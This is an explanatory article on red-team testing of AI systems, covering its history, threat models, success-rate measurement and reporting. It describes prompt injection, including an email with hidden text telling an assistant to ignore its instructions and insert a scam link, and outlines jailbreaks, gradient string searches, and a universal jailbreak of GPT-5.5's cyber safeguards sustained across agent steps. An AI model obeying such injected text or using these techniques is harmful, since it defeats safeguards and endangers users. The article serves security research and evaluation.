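# Red-team testing of AI systems: how it is designed, how its results are measured, and whether an attack's cost exceeds its payoff

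## What red-team testing of AI systems is

Red-team testing of an AI system means attacking the system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to learn how it fails. The testers are people or, increasingly, programs, and they act as attackers or sometimes as ordinary users who run into a fault by accident. A tester might spend a week trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, or might send a doctored email to an assistant that reads someone's inbox. Testers report the attacks that work, and the developer tries to fix the flaws they exposed.

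The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms defines a *red team* as an authorized group that imitates an adversary's attack on an organization so that the defenders can learn from it. Its definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* is looser and describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the developers. The AI definition does not mention an adversary, so it does not specify who the attacker is or how hard they would try. Some of the disagreement about what AI red teaming is for comes from this omission.

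### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red team" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the government in which the red team represented the Soviet Union.

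Red-team testing extended to computers in the 1960s, when time-sharing put many users' programs and data on one machine. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that RAND tried to break the controls of early time-sharing systems on the government's behalf. In 1972 a US Air Force panel led by the consultant James Anderson reported that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get around the security of existing systems. In an early comparison of a target's value with the effort of attacking it, the panel also warned that enemies would come to see how attractive Air Force data was and "how little effort is needed to subvert" the systems holding it.

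In an unusually well-documented exercise from that period, the Air Force attacked Multics, then the most secure operating system on the market. It had wanted the manufacturer, Honeywell, to strengthen Multics, and it attacked to get evidence after Honeywell replied that the system was secure enough. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) describes how the testers planted a trap door (a hidden way in, here made harmless) in the development machine at MIT, and how Honeywell then shipped it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. Nobody found the trap door until about a year after the Air Force published its report, which hinted that it existed. The testers had rehearsed their break-in on a duplicate machine, so the attack caused almost nothing unusual on the real target.

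Machine learning brought a different sort of flaw. A programmer can usually repair an ordinary security hole by changing a few lines of code, but a trained model has no faulty line to change. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the earliest known work to 1988 and dates the first attacks on spam filters to 2004. In 2013 separate groups around Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio found an effective general method. Szegedy's version, for an image classifier $f$, a picture $x$ and a wrong label $t$ of the attacker's choosing, looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the picture that produces the wrong label:

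$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the overall size of the change across all the pixels, which can be too small for a person to see. Later researchers applied the idea to physical objects, using printed eyeglass frames to fool face recognition and stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that more than a decade of work on defenses has made little progress.

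Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for attacks of this kind and for conventional security holes. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the work turned to language models, where the input can be any text and the failure may be a paragraph of dangerous advice instead of a wrong label. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-team exercise up to that time. A US executive order that year mentioned red-teaming eight times, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The government has since rescinded the order (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024).

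The newest targets are agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can browse, send messages or run code. Testers have to examine an agent's whole sequence of steps, not only its replies, because steps that each look innocent can together produce a harmful result, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). If an agent has a lasting memory, text that an attacker inserts there can also change what the agent does a week later. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its public red-teaming contest for agents with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026). The same month, the software-security foundation OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), with eight phases from planning to remediation.

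### An email assistant under attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) uses an example that covers most of the field's vocabulary to explain how Microsoft's red team describes an attack. An assistant built on a language model summarizes a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and include a certain link. The user reads the summary, trusts it and clicks the link, which might install malware or send private data to the scammer.

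This is a prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads make the system act for the attacker. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the scammer's email all reach the model as one stream of text, and models are bad at distinguishing commands from content. NIST compares it to a decades-old database flaw in which a command typed into a form gets executed. NIST calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection, and calls it "direct" when the user types in the instructions. In a worse variant, the email also tells the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

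Before testing such an assistant, a red team needs a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what access and resources they have, and what counts as success. For example, the attacker might be a scammer who has one afternoon and wants clicks on a link. The scammer can send email to the user but can't see the summaries, and the attack succeeds if the link appears in one. Small changes to the threat model can greatly change the result. If success requires the user to click, a summary containing an obviously suspicious link no longer counts. If the scammer can open an account with the same assistant, the scammer can rehearse the attack, much as the Multics testers could on their duplicate machine.

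The safeguards against the scammer include everything designed to stop misuse: the model's safety training, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and bans on abusive accounts. Which safeguards help depends on the threat model. For example, a ban does not stop a scammer who attacks from outside and never had an account.

The attacker can also be the user, who might ask the assistant to write a letter impersonating a bank and, when it refuses, reword the request until it complies. The wording that works is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak usually harms somebody outside the conversation, while a prompt injection often harms the user. A scammer can also combine the two by putting a jailbreak in the hidden text of a prompt injection.

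A jailbreak may work for one request and fail for the next, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. The same wording would get the user a fake invoice or a fake tax notice, for example. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks than about single successes because once someone has found one, reusing it takes almost no effort.

Somebody or something must also decide whether an attack has worked. This is the judge, a person or a program. *AgenticRed* (2026) writes the attacker's aim as finding a prompt $p$ such that

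$$J(T(p), I) = 1$$

where $I$ is the harmful intent, $T(p)$ is the target's reply to the prompt, and $J$ is the judge, which gives 1 if the reply serves the intent. For the scammer's link the judge can be trivial, because a few lines of code can check whether the link is in the summary. The bank letter is harder. A reply can sound compliant and be useless to a fraudster, and a judge that scores it as a success has found a failure that isn't there. Every attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been met, inherits such mistakes.

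Attacks also differ in whether the attacker adapts after failing. In a static attack, the tester writes a hundred doctored emails in advance, for example, and sends the same hundred to every assistant. In an adaptive attack, the tester sends one, sees that a filter caught it, changes the wording and tries again. Static attacks are easy to repeat and test every system on the same inputs, but real scammers don't stop at the first rejection, and *NAAMSE* (2026) points out that static tests underestimate the risk from people who refine their inputs. The history of image classifiers supports this. According to NIST, researchers repeatedly published defenses that had withstood weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. Failing a static test therefore still reveals a weakness, but passing one is only limited evidence that a system is secure.

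### How testers produce attacks, and what access they need

Security researchers sort attackers by what they know. A black-box attacker can use the system as any customer would but can't see its internals. A white-box attacker has full access to the system, including the model's parameters, which are the billions of numbers set by training. A gray-box attacker knows something in between, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

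The oldest way to attack a language model is to write prompts by hand, which needs only black-box access. NIST divides these attacks into two kinds. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for example by asking it to play a character who never refuses. Others put the request in a form that safety training did not cover but that the model still understands, such as a less common language. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that exercises give to human testers with those they give to AI agents doing the same job: humans can use their own judgment to turn a description of the context into a strategy, while agents can work through any interface but need the attack methods spelled out. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, some testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind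 of harm was easiest to produce and left the harder kinds alone.

A fixed template is a hand-written attack with a blank for the attacker's goal. A program fills the blank with one goal after another and sends each result to the target. Attacking a chatbot this way again requires only an ordinary account. Attacking the email assistant requires only the user's address, since anyone who has it can send text that the assistant will read. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) uses such templates as the baseline for comparison with methods that generate the injected text automatically. Templates are static attacks, so they have the weakness just described.

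In automatic methods, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the score to revise the prompt, with no person involved. This loop requires only black-box access, meaning the target's replies. It can also run across a whole conversation, as in an attack called Crescendo, which starts with harmless-looking messages and escalates gradually. Crescendo began as a manual technique, but a second language model can now write the messages. Some testers also use the judge's scores to train the attacker model. Testers with only black-box access may still know which model they are attacking, though an outside scammer may not. The main experiments in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* use an attacker model from the same family as the target, on the reasoning that an organization's own testers usually know which model they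 are testing.

An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and use them to compute a gradient, a set of numbers showing how a small change to each part of an input would raise or lower some score. The attacker computes the gradient for the probability of the desired reply, then changes the input to raise that probability. The 2013 attacks on image classifiers worked this way. Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixel values can, so a search over text uses the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then tests them. The result is often a near-gibberish string that makes the model comply when added to a request.

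How much this matters outside the laboratory is disputed. Bullwinkel and colleagues are skeptical because gradient searches take a lot of computation, most commercial systems don't give attackers the access these searches need, and, in their experience, basic techniques often work just as well. They also note that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums much more widely than computed strings do. But the lack of access protects a closed model less than it seems to, because an attacker can run the search on a model whose parameters anyone may download and then try the result on the closed one. NIST reports that such strings do carry over.

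### AI as the target and AI as the tool

The phrase "AI red teaming" can also mean using AI to attack other systems. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) reviews research of this kind, in which, for example, a program plans a break-in to an ordinary computer network. Such an attack tests the network, whereas red-team testing of AI systems tests the AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an early call for both kinds of red teaming, distinguished "AI-enabled cyber offense" from attacks on machine learning.

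Using AI as a tool for attacks is easy to confuse with testing AI as a target, because a single exercise can involve both, as when an attacker model writes prompts against a chatbot. Many chatbot tests also check whether a criminal could use the chatbot as a tool. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) ran 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. The test was motivated by fear of AI as a weapon, but it counts as red-team testing of an AI system because the testers attacked each model's refusal to help, not a network.

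### What an exercise should produce

Practitioners disagree about the scope of AI red-teaming. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, complains in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* that people use the term for every kind of AI testing, when red-teaming is only one phase of testing. Majumdar and colleagues worry instead that the practice is too narrow, because red teams test individual models and ignore the products, organizations and users around them. Feffer and colleagues examined six public exercises and found no standard for what a team should report afterward.

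There are four views of what that end product should be. Microsoft's team and others in the security tradition want a list of failures, preferably ones nobody had thought to look for. People who need to compare systems, or versions of one system, want a success rate, which is the share of attack goals that testers met under stated rules. Others argue that a determined attacker will eventually get through almost any defense, so they want to know how much effort it took, in attempts, expert hours or computation. A fourth group wants to compare the attacker's cost with the attacker's gain, since a scammer who must spend $500 to steal $50 will probably give up.

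## Red teaming as a search for unknown failures

Some people want a red-team exercise to produce a list of failures because nobody can write a test for a harm they haven't thought of. A benchmark has fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so its designers have to know beforehand what a bad answer looks like. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this one of their main lessons from Microsoft, under the heading "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking". When a model gains an ability that earlier models lacked, existing benchmarks still measure the old harms, and somebody has to look for new ones. In their example, which concerns persuasion, Microsoft's testers wanted to know whether a model could run a scam by voice. They jailbroke it into accepting the job, gave it notes on persuasion techniques, and connected it to ordinary speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced an automated scammer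 that could hold a spoken conversation. A set of written test questions would probably have missed this, because the danger came from combining the model with other tools.

The harm an output can do also depends on how the model is used. An invented detail that is harmless in a short story could injure a patient if it appears in a summary of their medical records. Red teams can fit their tests to the system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats as a key advantage over benchmarks.

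Counting the findings does not give a reliable score. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful reply, the team may still not know how often the prompt would work again, why it worked, or whether other people would call the reply harmful. Ordinary security holes are easier to assess, since testers can usually reproduce them, explain them and rate their severity.

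An empty list is even harder to interpret. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations of a certain kind, independently each time. A tester who tries fifty of those conversations will see nothing wrong with probability

$$(1-0.01)^{50} \approx 0.61$$

while a product that has a million of them a month will give the advice about ten thousand times. And this assumes that the tester thought of the right kind of conversation. If nobody did, the number of relevant attempts is zero and the team is certain to miss the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly warns that finding no risks doesn't show that the risks are low, particularly if the testers had little access or few resources.

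On this view, a red-team exercise produces knowledge that the developer lacked. Majumdar and colleagues want the team to ask what the developers did, or neglected to do, that could make the system fail in real use, and they see little value in collecting "gotcha" flags. Microsoft puts red teaming at the start of a longer process, where the red team identifies potential harms before anyone measures or manages them.

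### Designing an exercise

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise planning an attack by starting with the harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it, rather than starting with attack methods. For example, testers of a hypothetical hospital assistant that summarizes patient records might worry that a summary leaves out an allergy, or that the assistant shows one patient's record to another, and they would worry much less about swearing.

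The system's abilities also narrow the choice of attacks to test. A large model may understand instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into what looks like random characters, so an attacker could hide a request that way. A small model may not understand base64, and in that case testing it for this attack would waste the team's time.

Researchers have not always chosen well which harms to test for. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 covered only harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 covered only harms that almost everyone recognizes, such as leaking private information. A standard test is to ask a model how to build a bomb, although Wikipedia has related information. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the team estimate in advance what each part of the system is worth and how likely someone is to attack it.

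Next the team decides who the actor is and what access that person has. The actor may be innocent, so the hospital's plan should include a tired nurse who asks an ambiguous question as well as an outsider who hides instructions in a referral letter. Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a harmful reply to an innocent user is probably worse than the same reply to somebody who worked to get it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. If there is an attacker, the testers' resources should resemble the attacker's. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that testers with too small a budget can miss an attack that a serious adversary would manage, while too large a budget can make the danger look greater than it is.

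The team then works back from the harm to the ways an attacker could cause it. In one Microsoft operation, the harm was a leak of private user data, and the attack involved several parts of the product. The testers used prompt injections in a less common language to find the names of internal functions. They used another injection, hidden in outside content, to make the system write a script that called those functions, which they ran to extract the data. They wrote all the injections by hand. A team testing only for offensive replies would have had no reason to try these attacks.

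Who does the testing affects what the exercise finds. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed used chosen experts, crowds of paid workers or event visitors, and language models. People in the crowds spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, whereas two of the developers reported six or seven months of red-teaming before release. Experts may share the blind spots of whoever picked them. Crowds lack time and specialist knowledge, and a model used as a tester will mostly find the kinds of offense that its training data covers. None of the exercises gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and ample time, which might have widened the search. Employment also matters, because a company's own team may hesitate to recommend blocking a release, while outsiders may recommend it but have no power to enforce it.

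Before the attack starts, the testers and their host agree on rules of engagement, a practice that Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to copy from cybersecurity. The rules set out the scope, the threat model, what the testers must not touch, and when they may publish. The testers promise to stay within these limits, and the host promises not to sue those who act in good faith. The rules also need to cover containment. OpenAI reported that a configuration mistake let models reach the public internet during hacking exercises that Irregular, an outside testing company, had meant to isolate. The budget covers time, computation and expert hours, and it should include support for the testers, who may spend their days reading disturbing material. Microsoft's team has a process for letting people step away.

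The attack needs both people and software. Microsoft built an open-source tool, PyRIT, that holds sets of prompts, rewrites them in different encodings, runs automatic attacks and scores the replies. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, PyRIT can also repeat a prompt to estimate how often it causes a failure. People decide which risks deserve attention, design attacks that cross several parts of a system, and recognize harms that have no name yet. They also assess replies that software judges badly. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can spot hate speech well enough, but a specialist has to assess advice about medicine or chemical weapons.

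CSET observes that software also can't choose what sort of failure to look for. Human judgment doesn't scale easily either. At GRT 2, a public red-teaming event, a team of judges worked nonstop through a weekend to assess the submitted reports by hand.

The testers record each failure with the steps needed to reproduce it. Feffer and colleagues want a report to include, at a minimum, the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer did in response, and any other tests of the same system. They also want it to name the important risks that the team knowingly left untested. But only three of the six exercises they reviewed published any examples of harmful behavior, though one released all 38,961 of its attacks. None published its full cost.

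At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to fix them. Flaws can persist after they are reported. Researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data and told OpenAI, but Feffer and colleagues report that OpenAI changed ChatGPT only after the researchers published, 90 days later. Sinha and colleagues note that Google later released models with the same weakness. They recommend treating a flaw with no known fix as a class of flaws, so that fixing one example doesn't count as resolving the whole class, and building other safeguards around the model.

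Finally, the team attacks again, because a repair can fail or create a new problem. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair, which it calls break-fix cycles. The company aimed to make attacks more expensive, since it doesn't expect to make them impossible.

### Two failures that Microsoft found

By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had completed over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. The team describes each attack by the system targeted, the actor, the tactics and techniques, the weakness exploited, and the impact. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as getting past the defenses, and a technique is the method used at that stage. Where possible, the team takes both from MITRE's public catalogs of attackers' methods so that other security teams can recognize them. Two of its case studies differ greatly when described this way.

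| | Text on an image | Outdated video component |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that reads images and text | An AI application that processes video |
| Actor | A hostile user | A hostile user |
| Tactics and techniques | Get access to the model; evade its safeguards with instructions placed in a picture | Scan the application's services; send a doctored video file; gain wider privileges |
| Weakness | Too little safety training | An old version of the video software FFmpeg |
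| Impact | The model produces illegal content | The attacker may reach internal resources |

In the image case, the model usually refused when the testers typed a request for illegal content, but it often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. Its developers had evidently trained it to refuse typed requests much more thoroughly than requests shown in images.

In the video case, the AI model had little to do with the failure. The service used an old version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, that allowed a doctored file to make the service send requests into its own internal network. The product team installed a secure version and moved the component into an isolated environment with no access to the network.

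A benchmark of harmful prompts would have missed the video flaw, because the attack needed no prompt, and a scan for outdated software would have missed the image flaw. These cases are good evidence for searching broadly, but Microsoft chose which ones to publish, and a few successes don't show how many failures the team missed. The image flaw is harder to fix permanently than the video flaw, because a model that has learned to refuse instructions in pictures may still follow them in a new format.

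### What outside experts add

Developers have reasons to favor their own test results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outsiders protect the company against blind spots and "self-confirmation". Some outside organizations run their own tests on early versions of a model. For GPT-5, these tests covered hacking, laboratory planning and deception, among other things. Testers in cybersecurity and biology tried the model with and without its safeguards, and some organizations could read its reasoning, where they might notice if it was hiding what it could do.

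Subject experts also bring a sense of what would help a real person do damage. OpenAI gave biology experts a version of the model that answers any request and asked them to try their own scenarios from start to finish. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with someone of their own experience. A chemist or virologist can tell step-by-step help from a fluent summary, which an ordinary tester may be unable to do.

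Outsiders can also review a method when repeating the work would be impractical. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it for dangerous tasks to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the large laboratories could do this, so OpenAI showed its methods and results to outside assessors. OpenAI changed the training process in response to their criticism and explained why it rejected some of their recommendations.

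The clearest example of skilled attackers making a difference is more recent. OpenAI reports that expert testers at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, even when the model was acting as an agent over many steps. The testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build software that carried the jailbreak from one step to the next and kept it in place after the safeguards had blocked a request. Someone who only typed prompts into a chat window could have concluded that the safeguards were much stronger than they were.

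Even good outside evaluators need adequate access, information and time, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) complain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that all three are often limited. Evaluators' independence has limits too. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but its contracts require them to submit publications for approval. OpenAI says it checks these for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Even so, readers of a favorable report can't know how the same review would have changed an unfavorable one.

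### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). According to the European Commission, this covers only the few companies with the most advanced models. They can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other suitable means, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the code must run open-ended tests for unexpected behavior, with red-teaming as one of several accepted methods, and must test their safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*). They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that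 has already passed assessment or an early search finds nobody suitable. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, NIST's catalog of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes red-team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems", as quoted by Majumdar and colleagues. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, also refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its Generative AI Profile when discussing how to design an exercise.

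### Reassurance without information

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues doubted that the term "red-teaming" was defined clearly enough to base legal testing requirements on. They wrote that treating it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", precautions that make people feel safer without making them safer. They reviewed six exercises. Testers found harmful behavior in all of them, but no developer decided against releasing the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. A developer could therefore use red-teaming as a stamp of approval without explaining what it found or changed. When NIST invited public comments, even companies with experience of red-teaming asked for concrete guidance.

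The term "red teaming" is still used loosely, so two companies can both truthfully say they red-teamed a model after doing quite different work. Microsoft's red team includes conversations in which a tester plays a user in distress, to see whether a chatbot responds badly. OpenAI uses the term for stress tests of particular safeguards and has a separate name for open-ended trials by its biology experts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the criticism that AI red teaming is fragmented and lacks standard methods. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which is about protecting AI companies from spies and saboteurs, warns of a false sense of security because organizations often give red teams too few resources, restrict what they may attack, or have no way to make anyone fix the problems the teams find.

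This charge is serious, but it is mostly about what companies do with the findings and how they announce them, and it is a weak argument against the search itself. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that red-teaming in all six exercises revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They relied on public information about exercises from 2023 or earlier, and they concede that companies may do more in private.

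The later replies mostly ask for more rigorous practice. Majumdar and colleagues agree that red-teaming becomes "performative" when there is no process for turning findings into fixes, and they want organizations to track each problem, rank it, repair it and check the repair. OpenAI now recommends that an evaluation report state the exact claim tested, the safeguards in place, the number of attempts, and the time and money spent. Readers can then tell whether "we found nothing" followed two months of expert work or one afternoon.

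The objection holds against a bare announcement that a company has red-teamed its model, but it is much weaker against a report that lists the failures, the repairs and the untested areas. Publication rights are harder to settle. Under the EU code, a company generally can't delay publication of outside evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, but this rule applies to monitoring models already on the market, while the contracts OpenAI has published concern tests before release.

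### Testing the model and neglecting the system

Even a careful red-teaming report can be about the wrong target. Sinha and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the "security theater" paper, compared which stages of an exercise were covered in 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional cyber red-teaming. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, but none reported agreeing on terms with the host beforehand, scanning the target, analyzing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described an attack on an AI component.

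Attackers ignore this division of labor and will use whichever part is weakest. Testing the parts separately can also misjudge the whole system, because components that are each safe may interact badly. A system can also be safe when one of its components isn't. If the imaginary hospital assistant has no technical means of opening a second patient's record, a jailbreak can't make it leak that record, even if the model gives in. A team that tested only the model would report a failure without learning that the rest of the system prevents the leak.

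Some people want to keep AI red teaming separate from cybersecurity. They argue that AI differs in kind from other software, that it needs its own centers for reporting flaws, and that imposing cybersecurity's habits could stifle a young, fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities can't be separated even though the technologies differ, because an attacker takes whichever path is easiest. They accept that cyber teams need people who understand AI, so the disagreement is partly over who should organize the work. Sinha and colleagues have the better argument on the need to test whole products, and Microsoft's video case supports them.

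The paper counts measure what researchers published, and academics can get hold of a model far more easily than a company's internal network, so the counts don't prove that companies neglect their systems. In their comments to NIST, OpenAI and Mozilla each recommended evaluating both models and systems. The EU code, however, also emphasizes models. It applies to general-purpose models and not to AI systems, although signatories agree to take account of the software around a model. Majumdar and colleagues would widen the search further by having a red team ask whether a project needs AI, before there is anything to attack.

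### Why a list of failures can't rank systems

If one team finds twelve failures in one assistant and another team finds five in its competitor, the first assistant may be worse, or its testers may have had six months while the others had a weekend. They may also have counted every rewording of a jailbreak as a new failure. Using the same team for both wouldn't fully solve the problem, because good testers follow up whatever looks promising in each system and so run two different tests. Adapting in this way helps them find unexpected failures, but the more they adapt, the less comparable their totals are.

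A hospital choosing between two products needs to know which is safer, and a developer needs to know whether this month's version is better than the last. Either comparison requires the same goals, number of attempts and rule for success on both sides. Two attack success rates aren't comparable just because both are percentages. *Red Teaming*, a paper that applies measurement theory from the social sciences, argues that people generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems.

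## Attack success rates and when they can be compared

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading, because the rate is a share of goals and not of attacks. Suppose a tester has 100 goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, and tries each one ten times. Under a common rule, a goal counts as met if any of its ten tries works, so a tester who meets 30 goals reports 30%, even if only 30 of the 1,000 tries succeeded. With $n$ goals and $K$ tries at each,

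$$\text{rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k \le K} J(R_{ik})$$

where $R_{ik}$ is the system's reply on try $k$ at goal $i$, and the judge $J$ gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A tester can raise this rate by raising $K$, without finding a better attack.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when attack success rates can show that one system is safer than another, or that one jailbreak is stronger. They compare the problem to a drug trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. Doctors use these figures to help predict how future patients will do. If the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one, the comparison would not show which drug was better, however many patients they enrolled.

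Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the two rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, do not meet this condition. *Measurement validity* means that each rate accurately estimates its own quantity. To meet both conditions, testers need a more detailed threat model than most of them write, one that also states how common each attacker goal is and how many tries attackers get. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that only look for examples of failure, because showing that a failure exists doesn't require a rate.

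### Counting the best of many tries

Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a paper by Huang and colleagues about Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. Huang and colleagues' new method leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks its words. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for this method and 0.31 for GCG, a gradient search that adds a near-gibberish string to the request.

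They had counted the two differently. For GCG they ran 500 steps of search on each request, took the last string and sampled one reply. For their own method they tried 49 settings and sampled eight replies with each, which gives 392 replies per request. A scoring program picked the most promising of the 392, and the judge ruled on that one. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 392 tries works is

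$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

So two methods that are equally strong on every try could score 98% and 1%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 might still reflect a real difference, but we can't tell from the published numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would take 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced along the way and count a goal as met if any of them worked.

They also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, with 100 requests and 49 replies to each request at each of the 49 settings. The success rate on a single try stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. This can happen because the single-try rate is an average, which doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. If 20 requests out of 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the rate is 0.2 on one try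 and still 0.2 after 49. If all 100 requests work one time in five, the rate on one try is again 0.2, but after 49 tries nearly every request has worked at least once. More random settings gave a small chance of success to requests that had previously had almost none, and 49 tries were enough for some of those requests to succeed.

An attacker who can repeat a request many times may hardly need a jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, but gave the jailbreaks about 50 tries per request and the unmodified requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, 50 times each, at a setting that made its output very random. The repeated requests achieved 83% of their goals. In the original study, which used a different judge, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model and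 most others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the unmodified request.

Best-of-many still suits the case of somebody who wants one working recipe, since they will ask again after a refusal and can look through hundreds of replies for a good one. The tired nurse from the hospital example asks once, so the single-try rate describes that risk better. A scammer who hides instructions in emails can send more of them but can't see which ones worked. The number of tries should follow from the threat model. Even then, the rate doesn't show how long the first success took or how much computation it used.

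The formula above correctly converts a single-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt rate only if every goal is equally hard. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often Gray Swan's strong prompt injections succeeded against an Anthropic model. One attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. Independent attempts at that rate would predict 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some goals were evidently much harder than others, and repeated attempts helped little against the hardest. A rate reported for only one number of attempts therefore can't be converted to match a rate reported for another.

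### Harmful requests that aren't harmful

Two attack success rates can be calculated with the same goals, number of tries and judge, and still measure something other than safety. In the study by Chu and colleagues, models complied with 31% to 52% of the unmodified requests on the first try, and with 80% to 94% in some categories, such as adult content. Either the models had little protection or the requests were badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many did not ask for anything that providers forbid. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how subscriptions to adult websites work.

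The political activities category was similar. They judged that answering one of its ten requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that seven were borderline and that two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented these as attacks that succeeded despite OpenAI's ban. A developer could improve a model's score on a test like this by making the model refuse questions it should answer.

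Success rates are also hard to compare between categories because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the requests. A model may fail more often on adult content than on hate speech because the adult-content requests were easier to get past it. If the testers drew their requests from what users really send, the two rates could be compared. They would then measure how often each kind of failure happens in ordinary use, but not how often a determined attacker would succeed, since an attacker chooses requests differently.

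### How the judge's mistakes change the rate

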